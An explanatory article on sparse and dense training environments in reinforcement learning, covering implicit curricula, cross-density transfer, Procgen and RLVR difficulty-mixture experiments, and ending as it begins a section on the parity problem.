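# Sparse and dense training environments in reinforcement learning: implicit curricula and transfer to harder settings

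## What are sparse and dense training environments, and what is an implicit curriculum?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a maze, a video game, a simulated road or a mathematics problem. At each step the agent's *policy*, usually a neural network, takes in the current state and outputs an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. This repeats until the agent reaches an end state, such as the exit or a crash, and one such run is an *episode*. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the *return* as the sum of all rewards in an episode, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return. Because the agent gathers its own data by trying actions, a policy that never finds a reward has very little to learn from.

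An agent that trains in a single maze tends to learn that maze and little else. Researchers therefore often train agents in many environments generated by a program, as in Procgen, a suite of video games with generated levels. The program usually has adjustable settings, often including the number of obstacles. If the agent will face crowded environments, should it train in crowded ones, emptier ones, or a mixture?

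### Environments with a density setting

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of environments using a variable *c*, called the context. The context can be a random seed or a list of settings such as friction and obstacle count. It stays fixed within an episode but may change between episodes. A probability distribution *p(c)* determines how often each context occurs. An *environment distribution* is such a distribution over training or test environments, for example "mazes with 25 randomly placed walls".

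*Density* is the number of obstacles, walls, vehicles or other interacting elements in an environment relative to its size. Twenty pillars in a hall of 100 square metres give a density of 0.2 per square metre, and the same twenty in 400 square metres give 0.05. "Sparse" and "dense" are relative, with no agreed threshold between them. For language models, the nearest counterpart is the number of steps in a problem, though the analogy is looser.

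*Zero-shot transfer* means testing a trained policy in new environments with no further training. In Kirk and colleagues' definition, the agent trains for a fixed number of steps and episodes in the training contexts and is scored by its expected return in the test contexts. The test densities can fall between those the agent saw in training or beyond them. For example, the random baseline in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) places between 0 and 60 wall blocks in a maze, so a maze with 90 blocks would be outside its range. This baseline uses *domain randomisation* (DR), which draws training environments at random from a fixed range.

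*Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation* is performance on environments that the training distribution never or almost never produces. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) gives the example of mazes with denser obstacles than those in training, and adds that transfer is still possible when both kinds of maze share the same observations and the same rules of movement and reward. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), a study of simulated hide-and-seek, provides an early example. When policies trained in games with one to three hiders played games with four to six, the hiders' reward declined only gradually.

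### Explicit and implicit curricula

A curriculum orders training from easy to hard. Its usual aim is to teach a task that is too difficult to learn from scratch, as Narvekar et al. (2020) describe in their survey, *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*. In an *explicit curriculum*, a person or an algorithm changes the training environments over time. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalizes this as a sequence of context distributions *q*₀, *q*₁, …, *q*<sub>T</sub>. Each step updates the policy on data from the current distribution, and training is judged only by the final policy's performance on a separate target distribution *μ*.

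Density is a natural variable to schedule in a curriculum. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) trains a drone policy first among few obstacles and then among many. At the switch, it keeps the network layers that encode the surroundings and resets the layer that chooses actions, so that the drone explores again. But the order of difficulty is often assumed. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts levels of a road-crossing game along four axes, including the number of car lanes, and assumes that a higher value on any axis makes a level harder.

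Some algorithms use the agent's recent errors to choose the next environment. Prioritized Level Replay, one of the methods in Jiang's thesis, replays the levels with the highest estimated learning potential. The curriculum is explicit in the sense used here because an algorithm changes what the agent trains on, even though nobody specifies an easy-to-hard order.

An *implicit curriculum* is an order of learning that arises without anyone scheduling the training examples. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) used the phrase in *When Do Curricula Work?* for the order in which an image classifier learns its examples when training samples them at random. They counted an image as learned at the first pass through the data in which the network classified it correctly and continued to do so in every later pass. They found that similar networks learn images in a similar order. In *On the Emergence of Implicit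 Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which trains a language model on problems whose final answers a program can check. In their account, a model trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems progresses from easy to hard without any schedule. Progress is smooth when difficulty rises in small steps, but large steps produce long plateaus.

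### Two claims under one name

People who say that sparse environments form an implicit curriculum for dense ones may have either of two things in mind.

The *ordering claim* is that an agent trained on a fixed mixture of sparse and dense environments, with no schedule, masters the sparse ones earlier. *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2024) makes a claim of this type about uniformly sampled game levels.

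The *transfer claim* is that an agent trained on a distribution of sparse environments does at least as well on dense tests as an agent trained on a distribution of dense ones. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent trained in a noise-free game with one trained in a noisy version, scoring both in the noisy version. This is the right experimental design for testing the transfer claim, but the study varied noise rather than density, so its results bear on the claim only by analogy.

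Neither claim implies the other. An agent can learn a mixture of mazes in perfect easy-to-hard order without that order helping it, ending up no better on dense mazes than an agent that never trained on sparse ones. An agent can also transfer well after training at a single low density, with no easy-to-hard progression.

One way to test whether learning the easy part of a mixture first matters is to remove it. In *Reinforcement Learning via Auxiliary Task Distillation* (2024), a simulated robot learning to rearrange objects mastered an easy set of episodes before a hard set, although nothing in the training enforced that order. When the experimenters left out a simpler picking task, the robot failed to learn the hard episodes at all. This is much stronger evidence of a working curriculum than the learning order alone, although picking up an object is a different task rather than the same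 task in a sparser room.

### Dense environments and sparse rewards

"Sparse" can also describe rewards in this field. *Reward sparsity*, meaning how rarely the agent receives reward, is separate from the density of the environment. For example, an agent could receive reward for every metre it gains in a hall full of pillars, but only on reaching the exit in an empty hall.

The two properties are nonetheless linked in practice, because an untrained agent reaches its reward less often when there are more obstacles in the way. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of passing each pillar without crashing, a crash ends the episode, and the only reward is at the far end of the hall. With 3 pillars in the way, the agent gets the reward in about half of its attempts (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With 20 pillars and the same reward rule, it gets the reward in about one attempt in a hundred (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01).

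Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, show how misleading it can be to read reward sparsity off the rules of an environment. They define reward density as the share of possible moves that pay:

D = (number of moves with a reward above the base level) / (number of all moves)

In their small test environment, 3 of the 101 possible moves give reward, so D is about 0.030. They then blocked up to four unrewarded moves, which is roughly what adding a wall does. D rose to 3/97, about 0.031, but a randomly moving explorer reached the exit *less* often over 200,000 steps. They chose the blocked moves by hand, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often. It is a good reason to measure how often the agent actually receives reward. Extra elements can also make reward more common, as in Pac-Man, where each food pellet earns points.

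Agents in sparse training environments therefore often receive reward more frequently than agents in dense ones. Experimenters can separate the effect of density from the effect of reward frequency by keeping the layout and changing the rewards. In a grid game where agents must pass laser beams to reach the exit, Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. With this reward, the agents learned a good policy significantly faster in the same rooms. If a similar reward let a dense-trained agent catch up with a sparse-trained one, rare reward would probably be the reason it had lagged behind.

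### A worked example

A *cross-density table* shows results with training density in the rows and test density in the columns. The invented numbers below are the percentages of test mazes solved by three agents, each trained for the same total number of steps. Half of the mixed agent's training mazes are sparse and half are dense.

| Trained on | Sparse tests | Dense tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse mazes | 90 | 60 |
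| Dense mazes | 55 | 50 |
| Mixed mazes | 88 | 68 |

In the dense column, the sparse-trained agent beats the dense-trained agent by 60 to 50, so sparse mazes were the better preparation at this training budget. The transfer claim holds for this one setting. We don't know whether the dense-trained agent would have caught up with twice the steps, or what caused the difference. Dense mazes usually have longer routes as well as more walls, and either could be responsible. The result also doesn't test the ordering claim, since neither agent trained on a mixture.

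The mixed agent beats the dense-trained agent by 68 to 50 although only half of its mazes were dense, so replacing some dense mazes with sparse ones helped. An implicit curriculum would explain that, but so would greater variety. To support the claim about learning order, the experimenter needs success rates on sparse and dense mazes at many points during training, not just a final score.

The remaining pair in that column, 68 against 60, is evidence against relying on sparse mazes alone. The mixed agent learned something from the dense mazes that it did not learn from the sparse ones. If a study reported only the sparse-trained and dense-trained agents, readers would not see this and might conclude that dense training is useless.

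Scores in the same column are much safer to compare than scores in the same row, because they come from the same tests. The sparse-trained agent drops from 90 to 60 between the two kinds of test, but some of that loss may come from the tests themselves rather than from a failure of transfer, since a generator that places walls at random can seal off the exit.

### Learning failure or better transfer

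The 60 to 50 win for sparse training has two possible explanations. The dense-trained agent may have suffered a *learning failure*, meaning that it does badly on dense tests because it never learned its dense training environments. Or both agents may have learned their training environments, but what the sparse-trained agent learned transfers better to the tests. More training steps or a more helpful reward might erase the gap if it comes from a learning failure, but would do less if it comes from better transfer.

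Training success is the most useful measurement here because it helps explain why the dense-trained agent solved 50 per cent of the test mazes. If it was solving 52 per cent of its training mazes by the end of training, it had learned only about half of them, and the test result is no surprise. If it was solving 95 per cent, it had learned the training mazes but the skill did not transfer to the tests.

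That second case can arise only if the dense tests differ from the dense training mazes. The agent may have memorised a small fixed set of training mazes, or the tests may come from another generator or be denser still. When training and testing both draw unlimited fresh mazes from the same distribution, the success rates in training and testing are nearly equal. If sparse training wins in that setting, the dense-trained agent almost certainly failed to learn, because the sparse-trained agent has shown that at least 60 per cent of the dense mazes are solvable.

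Many papers report the generalisation gap, which is training performance minus test performance. This measure can be very misleading here, because an agent that scores 52 per cent in training and 50 per cent in testing has a gap of only 2 points and appears to generalise very well. Kirk and colleagues warn about this problem, noting that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

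Both patterns occur in real experiments. In *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), agents trained only on hard tasks consistently failed in both environments where they were compared, scoring 0.01 or less. In one environment, the agent must steer a point through a gate of varying width and position, so the experiment varied difficulty, not density. Agents trained only on easy tasks did well in that environment but quite poorly in the other.

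*Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (2021) found a small transfer advantage from training in simpler settings first. One simulated robot trained directly in a difficult environment with narrow corridors, while another trained on simpler parts before moving to the full environment. Both exceeded 80 per cent success in the difficult environment during training, but the second robot did slightly better in unseen environments. It followed an explicit curriculum that ended in the difficult environment, so the comparison did not test sparse training alone.

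The navigation experiment also gave both robots the same number of interactions. Without that control, one robot may do better only because it had more practice. Equal numbers of episodes can contain different numbers of steps, so a mixture that is half dense by episodes can be mostly dense by steps. Tan and colleagues sampled easy and hard levels with constant probability, but in the game they examined most closely, hard levels supplied the majority of steps for most of training because episode lengths differed.

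Even with equal budgets, a comparison of sparse and dense training can favour one of them if the budget is short. In their image-classification experiments, Wu and colleagues found that ordering examples from easy to hard gave no benefit at the standard 35,200 training steps but a clear benefit at 1,760. A comparison at a single budget can also miss a change in ranking, since sparse training may lead early and fall behind later.

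Results also depend on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the chance events in training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five dense-trained agents solve 5, 10, 70, 80 and 85 per cent of the dense tests, and five sparse-trained agents all score close to 60. The sparse-trained agents have the higher mean, about 60 against 50, but three of the five dense-trained agents beat all of them. The problem with dense training would then be that some runs never start learning, which would be visible in each run's training success.

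## Does training on a fixed mixture move from easy to hard by itself?

When researchers train an agent on a fixed mixture and track each kind of environment separately, the agent usually masters the easier ones first. It may still never master the hardest ones. Whether it does seems to depend a good deal on how large the gaps in difficulty are between the environments in the mixture.

### Opening up Procgen's levels

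The original Procgen was poorly suited to studying this. In each of its 16 games, a single number, the level ID, determined everything about a level. Users could choose an easy or a hard mode, but they couldn't set or read the number of lanes in Leaper, the road-crossing game. The two modes were also only a rough guide to difficulty. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) showed that levels within the easy mode differ greatly, and that some are harder than levels in the hard mode.

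C-Procgen, their rewritten version, makes the hidden settings visible and adjustable. A researcher can fix the number of enemies or platforms, run copies of a game with different settings side by side, and change the settings between episodes. Each combination of settings is what Kirk and colleagues call a context.

Tan and colleagues studied implicit curricula in nine of the games. For each game, they did five training runs of 25 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They drew each episode's context from the easy mode's usual distribution, which stayed the same throughout training. For each context, they recorded the agent's score, the number of steps it spent there and its *loss*, the error measure that training is meant to reduce. In PPO, part of the loss reflects how badly the network predicts future reward.

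Only some of these settings resemble density, such as the number of enemies in Dodgeball and the number of harmful objects in Fruitbot. Adding sections in Ninja or Coinrun mainly makes the course longer, and Maze varies the size of the maze rather than how tightly the walls fill it. The results therefore concern difficulty in general, including density.

### Easy first, but by what definition?

The main example was Ninja, in which the agent jumps between platforms while avoiding bombs. The contexts differ in the number of sections and the size of the gaps. Bombs also become more likely as the gaps widen, with a probability of 0 at the smallest gap setting, 0.25 at the middle one and 0.5 at the largest. The agent scored highly on levels with one section and the smallest gaps by the second of five checkpoints, but on levels with five sections and the largest gaps only by the last checkpoint.

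Tan and colleagues called a context easy if high scores came early in training and hard if they came much later. The finding that agents learn easy contexts first is therefore partly true by definition. It is still informative because the order follows the generator's settings. Agents succeeded later on contexts with more sections, wider gaps and more bombs, and the other eight games showed a similar shift.

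The loss also shifted from simpler contexts to more demanding ones, and at any given time it was highest in contexts of moderate difficulty. The paper's explanation is that the agent predicts its reward well where it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Its predictions are worst where it succeeds some of the time, and these errors produce the largest updates.

All of this is observation of ordinary training runs, so it bears only on the ordering claim.

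### Where the practice goes

The agent's practice was not concentrated where its loss was. In the middle of training, the loss in Ninja was still concentrated in easier contexts, although most steps came from hard ones. Tan and colleagues measured this mismatch with a quantity they call loss production efficiency. For training iteration *i*, it is

E<sub>i</sub> = (Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup> · l<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup>) / max<sub>c</sub> l<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup>

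where p is the share of steps that come from context *c*, and l is the average loss per step in that context. The value is 1 if every step comes from the context with the highest loss. Suppose an easy context supplies 20 per cent of the steps at a loss of 1.0, and a hard one supplies 80 per cent at a loss of 0.1. The efficiency is then 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. An even split of steps would raise it to 0.55.

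Averaging this over training gives one number per game. Games with lower efficiency tended to gain more from Prioritized Level Replay, which samples high-loss levels more often. This correlation is suggestive, but it comes from a small number of games that differ in many other ways. High loss is also an imperfect sign of useful practice. If a game's rewards are noisy, prediction errors stay high even when there is nothing left to learn.

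### Changing the sampling has its own cost

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) found in *DRED* that moving practice towards high-loss levels usually helps but can also backfire. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels from each of the 16 Procgen games, either sampling levels uniformly or favouring levels where the agent's reward predictions had larger errors. On levels outside the training set, error-based sampling averaged 130 per cent of the uniform method's score. In Leaper, the score was 7.1 with error-based sampling and 4.5 with uniform sampling.

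In three games, however, prioritised sampling did not improve scores on the test levels and lowered scores on the training levels. In Miner, one of the three, the training score fell from 12.6 to 11.3. Garcin and colleagues then varied the number of training levels in Miner. Adding levels raised test scores under uniform sampling, but under prioritised sampling test scores did not improve and training scores dropped.

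The prioritised agent had learned the levels it was practising. When the experimenters weighted its training levels by how often it visited them, its score was in line with the uniform agent's. The problem was that those levels were an unrepresentative selection. To measure the resulting loss, Garcin and colleagues defined the *shift-induced gap*, or ShiftGap:

ShiftGap = Σ<sub>i</sub> P(i) · V<sub>i</sub> − (1/n) · Σ<sub>i</sub> V<sub>i</sub>

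Here *n* is the number of original training levels, P(i) is the probability of sampling level *i*, and V<sub>i</sub> is the agent's expected return on it. If an agent scores 12 on a level it sees 80 per cent of the time and 7 on a level it sees the other 20 per cent, its average during training is 11, its unweighted average over the two levels is 9.5, and its ShiftGap is 1.5. Uniform sampling has a ShiftGap of zero by definition. In Miner, the ShiftGap matched the prioritised agent's shortfall on the training levels to within measurement error.

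This experiment was an intervention, because the researchers changed the sampling rule and kept the game and the algorithm the same. It shows one clear advantage of a fixed mixture, which keeps the proportions its designer chose even if much of the practice is wasted. Training only on sparse environments and testing on dense ones is an extreme case of the kind of shift a fixed mixture avoids, so any benefit from easier learning has to outweigh the harm from that shift.

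The timing of new levels also affects performance. In a separate grid-navigation task, Garcin and colleagues compared two versions of a method that creates new levels by editing old ones. Many of the edited levels broke patterns that the target levels shared, such as moss tending to grow near the goal. The version that gave edited levels full weight from the start performed significantly worse than the one that phased them in gradually.

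### Removing part of the mixture

To test whether the agent needs the whole mixture, Tan and colleagues sorted each game's contexts into easy, medium and hard groups, based on the earlier loss patterns. They trained new agents with one group masked out, again for five runs each, and tested them on all contexts, including the masked ones. The effects they highlight differ from game to game.

| Game | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
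|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun | – | learning stalled | overall score rose |
| Heist | learning stalled | overall score rose | overall score rose |
| Ninja | – | learning stalled | – |
| Climber | – | – | overall score rose |

The three versions presumably leave out the easy, medium and hard groups in that order, which is how the paper lists them. If so, the agent needed the easy contexts in Heist and the medium ones in Coinrun and Ninja. In Coinrun, an agent that could practise on both easy and hard levels still got stuck without the medium ones. This is an intervention, and removing a step stopped progress, as it did for the robot that couldn't learn to rearrange objects without a simpler picking task.

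The improvements are harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues suggest that the missing contexts were especially difficult, so removing them made the agent's practice more productive. Agents also performed well in many contexts they had never trained on, which fits the transfer claim. But a higher overall score can come entirely from the easier contexts. Because total training was fixed at 25 million steps, masking one group also left more practice for the others. To show that skipping hard contexts improves performance on them, we would need scores for the hard group alone, ideally with practice on the remaining groups held constant.

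Heist also fits poorly with a simple progression from easy to hard. Its score rose when the hard group was missing and, if the versions are read the same way, when the medium group was missing. So a medium group can be essential in one game and lower the score in another.

### Filling in the gaps

The opposite experiment, adding contexts, gave a clearer result in Leaper. The original easy mode has only four contexts, with zero, one, two or three lanes of traffic and an equal number of river lanes. Training moved through them slowly, with the loss concentrated first on the context with no lanes and then on the one with a single lane of each kind. By the end of training, the loss had still not concentrated on the hardest context, a sign that the agent had barely begun to learn it.

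Tan and colleagues then added six contexts to connect the original four. With all ten, the loss began to move towards the hardest context after about 2 million steps, and scores in a context generally began to rise quickly as its share of the loss grew. The added contexts prepared the agent to learn the hardest one earlier, even though that context's share of the episodes fell from a quarter to a tenth because all contexts were equally likely.

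Training on all 16 contexts with zero to three road lanes and zero to three river lanes made learning faster than in the original game, but the gain appeared smaller than with ten contexts. The full set includes lopsided combinations, such as three road lanes and no river, that may do little to bridge the original contexts. The experimenters tried the full set only in Leaper.

Older evidence of the same kind comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021) describes a system that solved 146 of 225 hard puzzles by training on their subproblems. As the researchers added unrelated puzzles to the training pool, up to 3,137 of them, the number solved rose in steps to 179. They attribute the gain to a smoother spread of difficulty, though the added puzzles also made the data more varied. An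 algorithm chose which subproblems to practise, so this was an explicit curriculum rather than a fixed mixture.

The same experiments show that a fuller pool doesn't always help much. Training on the combined subproblems of all 225 puzzles, instead of on each puzzle's own, raised the number solved from 115 to 146 with a graph neural network. With a convolutional network, a kind usually used for images, the number rose only from 103 to 105. Perhaps the convolutional network was less able to apply what it learned from one puzzle to another.

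### Why long problems give no signal

Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why gaps matter. It concerns RLVR for language models, with the length of a problem playing the role of difficulty. Their problem begins with a state *y*₀ and a list of L operations, *g*₁ to *g*<sub>L</sub>. Each operation turns one state into another, so that

y<sub>ℓ</sub> = g<sub>ℓ</sub>(y<sub>ℓ−1</sub>) for ℓ = 1, …, L

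The model writes down the successive states and receives a reward of 1 if the last one is correct and 0 otherwise, with no credit for correct intermediate steps.

The model is a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. An *attention* layer assigns weights to the operations in the list, which determine the one the model applies next. A second component then applies an operation to the current state. Huang and colleagues assume that this second component already works almost perfectly for single steps, and they freeze it. The model therefore only has to learn, through reinforcement learning, to look up the right operation at the right time. Before training, it spreads its attention evenly over the whole list.

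Now suppose there are *d* possible states and the list is long. Because its attention is spread so thinly, the model moves almost at random and reaches the correct final state in about 1 of *d* attempts. Those successes are lucky guesses that usually contain many wrong steps, so rewarding them provides almost no information about which choices to repeat. Huang and colleagues prove that the *gradient*, which training uses to change the weights, starts out exponentially small in L. It is at most of order *d*<sup>−Ω(L)</sup>, where Ω(L) is a quantity that grows at least in proportion to L.

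For short problems, up to a critical length *C*<sub>B</sub>, the final reward alone is enough to learn the task. *C*<sub>B</sub> depends on how sharply the frozen component distinguishes the correct next state from the others. The proof of vanishing gradients covers lengths beyond twice *C*<sub>B</sub>. The same transformer can learn problems longer than *C*<sub>B</sub> if a teacher supplies the correct state at each step, so the barrier comes from the reward rather than the network.

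Once the model starts to pick the right operations, two approximate formulas describe what happens:

success rate ≈ Δ<sup>L</sup>

gradient ∝ Δ<sup>L</sup> · (1 − Δ)

Here Δ is roughly the probability of getting a single step right. (Strictly, it is that probability minus the probability of one arbitrary wrong state, and the first formula leaves out the small chance of a lucky guess.) The factor Δ<sup>L</sup> makes the gradient tiny while the model still fails at length L, and 1 − Δ makes it tiny once the model has mastered that length. The model therefore gets a strong signal from each length only while it is partway through learning it. Tan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Procgen, where the loss peaked in contexts of moderate difficulty.

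### The hand-over from one length to the next

In a mixture, short problems can provide the signal that long ones lack. Huang and colleagues build their mixture from a starting length and a *difficulty ratio* R, with each new length equal to R times the previous one, rounded up:

L<sub>k</sub> = ⌈R · L<sub>k−1</sub>⌉

Training draws all lengths with equal probability throughout. If the shortest length is 2, a ratio of 1.5 between successive lengths gives 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, while a ratio of 4 gives 2, 8 and 32.

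Practice on short problems helps with long ones because the same attention weights serve both. The help becomes weaker as the list grows, because the right operation has more competitors. If the right operation receives *s* times as much weight as each wrong one, its share of the attention is

a = s / (s + L − 1)

With s = 7, the right operation gets 88 per cent of the attention at length 2, 78 per cent at length 3, 50 per cent at length 8 and only 18 per cent at length 32. A model can therefore appear close to mastering short problems while still failing on much longer ones.

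Training shifts from the shorter problems to the longer ones when the longer ones start to contribute as much to the gradient. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, this happens roughly when Δ<sup>L</sup> for the longer length grows as large as 1 − Δ for the shorter. The two mixtures reach this point under very different conditions.

The table below shows a simplified calculation with invented settings. There are 1,000 states. The correct next state has weight 1000<sup>2a</sup>, and about a thousand wrong ones have weight 1 each. The third column gives the model's error rate per step on the *shorter* problems at the hand-over, and the last gives the gradient those problems still supply, Δ<sup>L</sup>(1 − Δ).

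| Ratio | Hand-over | Errors per step | Remaining gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 to 3 | 10% | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 3 to 5 | 7% | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 5 to 8 | 6% | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 8 to 12 | 6% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2 to 8 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 4 | 8 to 32 | 0.5% | 0.005 |

With a ratio of 1.5, the model still makes many mistakes on one length when the next begins to contribute. The two lengths then improve together, which Huang and colleagues call a relay. With a ratio of 4, the model must be almost perfect at length 2 before length 8 contributes much. By then it has little left to learn from length 2, so the signal is about 7 to 15 times weaker just when training depends on it. Scores stay flat for a long time, although practice on short problems slowly sharpens the attention. Once success on the longer problems becomes visible, their own gradient drives the learning and the score rises quickly.

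The proofs make the difference much larger. They measure the plateau from the moment one length reaches 99 per cent success until the next reaches 1 per cent. Leaving aside factors common to both cases, its duration is

large R: about *d*<sup>C<sub>B</sub> − 1</sup>

moderate R: at most *d*<sup>C<sub>B</sub>R/(C<sub>B</sub> + R) − 1</sup>

If *C*<sub>B</sub> were 10, the exponent would be 9 for a large ratio, but at most about 1.9 for a ratio of 4 and 0.7 for a ratio of 2. A ratio is "large" here if it grows without limit as the number of states grows. Any constant ratio of 2 or more counts as moderate, so a ratio of 4 formally belongs to the relay case. The "stall" at that ratio is a longer wait that may exceed the training budget, and there is no proof that progress stops. The theorems don't cover a ratio of 1.5 or a starting length below *C*<sub>B</sub>.

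The theorems also rely on a very clean setting. Apart from the single attention layer and the frozen component, they assume that:

- the operations form a mathematical group in which order matters, so that applying them in the wrong order rarely gives the right answer;
- the number of states tends to infinity;
- each update follows the exact average gradient, without the noise of a finite number of attempts;
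- problems differ only in length.

The last assumption matters most when applying the theory to dense environments. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems in practice may also require rarer skills. A crowded room, for example, might require an agent to squeeze through a narrow gap, which it would never practise in an empty one. The theory also evaluates the model only on the lengths in its training mixture. It explains how training on a mixture can make the hardest problems in that mixture learnable, but its results don't cover problems longer than any in training.

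### Testing the theory on small and large models

Huang and colleagues first tested the predictions on a small model like the one in their proofs. They used 96 states arranged in a cycle, where the order of operations makes no difference. This property breaks one of their assumptions, though they expect the effect to be mild at the lengths they tested. When they trained the model on problems of a single length, it learned quickly if the problems had 5 steps but stayed on a plateau if they had 15 or 45.

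They then trained on two mixtures. With lengths of 5, 15 and 45, a ratio of 3 between successive lengths, performance improved first on the shorter problems and then on the longer ones, with only short plateaus. With lengths of 5 and 35, a ratio of 7, success on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout. This comparison varies the mixture directly, and it is informative because the mixture that worked had the greater maximum length, 45 instead of 35. That mixture also devoted a smaller share of training to its longest length, a third instead of a half.

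The researchers used multiplication to test real language models. Each prompt asked for the product of two N-digit numbers, and the model received a reward only for the exact answer. The researchers trained two small open Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, for 1,000 updates each. At regular intervals, they tested the models on 200 separate problems for each digit length.

When trained on numbers of a single length, the smaller model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy within 100 updates on three or four digits, but scored zero for the entire run on five digits. The larger model succeeded at four, five and six digits.

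The mixed runs compared small and large gaps:

| Model | Smaller gaps | Larger gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 digits | 3, 6, 9 digits |
| 4 billion parameters | 4, 6, 10 digits | 4, 10, 18 digits |

With smaller gaps between digit lengths, accuracy rose in steps. Each length began to improve quickly soon after the previous one had improved substantially, and even the hardest length in the mixture was solved some of the time. With larger gaps, there was a long plateau before the next length began to improve, and accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero.

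The comparison on the smaller model is more convincing because both of its mixtures run from three to nine digits. The larger model's mixtures end at different lengths, and that model might not have learned 18-digit multiplication in 1,000 updates whatever it practised first. Even on the smaller model, the smoother mixture has more variety as well as smaller gaps. But extra practice on the hardest length can't explain its success, because nine-digit problems made up only a seventh of it, compared with a third of the other mixture.

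Going from three digits to six doubles the digit count, which is a moderate increase under the theorems, but digit count may understate the jump in difficulty. Long multiplication of two N-digit numbers involves N² single-digit products, so the same step quadruples the number of products, from 9 to 36. This makes it hard to use the theory to choose a safe ratio for any real task. The same problem would arise with obstacles, since doubling their number could make a room slightly harder to cross or nearly impassable.

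After training on only four, five or six digits, the larger model could multiply numbers of up to nine digits, but its accuracy fell sharply at greater lengths. The smaller model's training on three or four digits also carried over to neighbouring lengths. Practice on four-digit problems apparently improved its five-digit multiplication more than practice on five-digit problems, which had achieved nothing. This is a case of the transfer claim in which the direct training was a learning failure.

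Long plateaus followed by sudden jumps also occur in RLVR experiments on tasks other than multiplication. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports them in models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters learning to write programs, such as simulations of bouncing balls. In one run, performance collapsed when training continued. These experiments compare models and types of task rather than gap sizes, so we can't tell from them whether a delayed hand-over caused the plateaus.

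### Which easy problems help?

Whether easy problems help depends on more than the size of the gap between them and the hard ones. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several kinds of easy problem in the same mixture. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, in which branches lead out from a central point. The model sees a list of connections and must give the full path from the centre to the end of one branch. On graphs with ten branches of length ten, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters never found a correct answer, so it received no reward and learned nothing. Three methods designed to help when rewards are rare also failed.

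Replacing half of the training set with graphs of five branches of length five solved the problem, with no change to the learning algorithm. Two other sets of easy graphs, one with two branches of length five and the other with five branches of length two, did not solve it. With either set, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model learned the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half.

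The model's written reasoning suggests why some of the easy sets didn't help with harder graphs. After practising on graphs with two branches, the model often explored just two branches of a large graph and then committed to an answer. After practising on branches of length two, where it could look up the answer directly in the list of connections, it showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. Both strategies earned full reward on the easy problems but were useless on the hard ones. The failed sets were also further from the target in size. The number of branches times their length was 10 for each failed set, 25 for the set that worked and 100 for the target. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of this gap from the effect of the skills the easy problems teach.

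Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in every available level of difficulty, since it is hard to know in advance which one will help. A model trained on an equal mixture of all four types of graph learned the hard task. That mixture included the five-by-five graphs already known to work, so the result shows that the unhelpful graphs did no serious harm, but not that variety can make up for a missing intermediate step.

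Their experiments also include a comparison that the Procgen study lacks, because they test all three training sets on the same hard problems. Training on the ten-by-ten graphs alone gave 0 per cent accuracy, training on the five-by-five graphs alone gave about 65 per cent, and training on an equal mixture gave about 85 per cent. Including the hard problems therefore helped once the model could earn some reward from them. These figures come from one small model on one artificial task. Because training on the larger graphs alone failed completely, the results don't show how the three sets would compare if the model had learned slowly from those graphs.

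## How can sparse examples make dense ones learnable?

In the star-graph experiments, a language model that learned nothing from large graphs alone could learn them once its training set also included smaller ones. Theorists have studied a much simpler problem in which sparse examples also make dense ones learnable, and a few lines of algebra show why. It is a *supervised learning* problem, meaning that every training example comes with its correct answer. The learner doesn't have to explore to find a reward, so rare reward can't explain any difficulty in learning from dense examples.

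### The parity problem

Suppose a panel has 100 switches, six of which control a lamp. Flipping any one of the six toggles the lamp, and the other 94 do nothing. The learner sees many snapshots of the panel and the lamp and has to work out the rule.

In mathematical form, the input is a list of *d* bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of *k* of them:

y = x<sub>1</sub> · x<sub>2</sub> · … · x<sub>k</sub>

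The relevant bits come first here for convenience, but the learner doesn't know which ones they are. This function is called a *parity* because the label depends only on whether the number of −1s among the relevant bits is even or odd.

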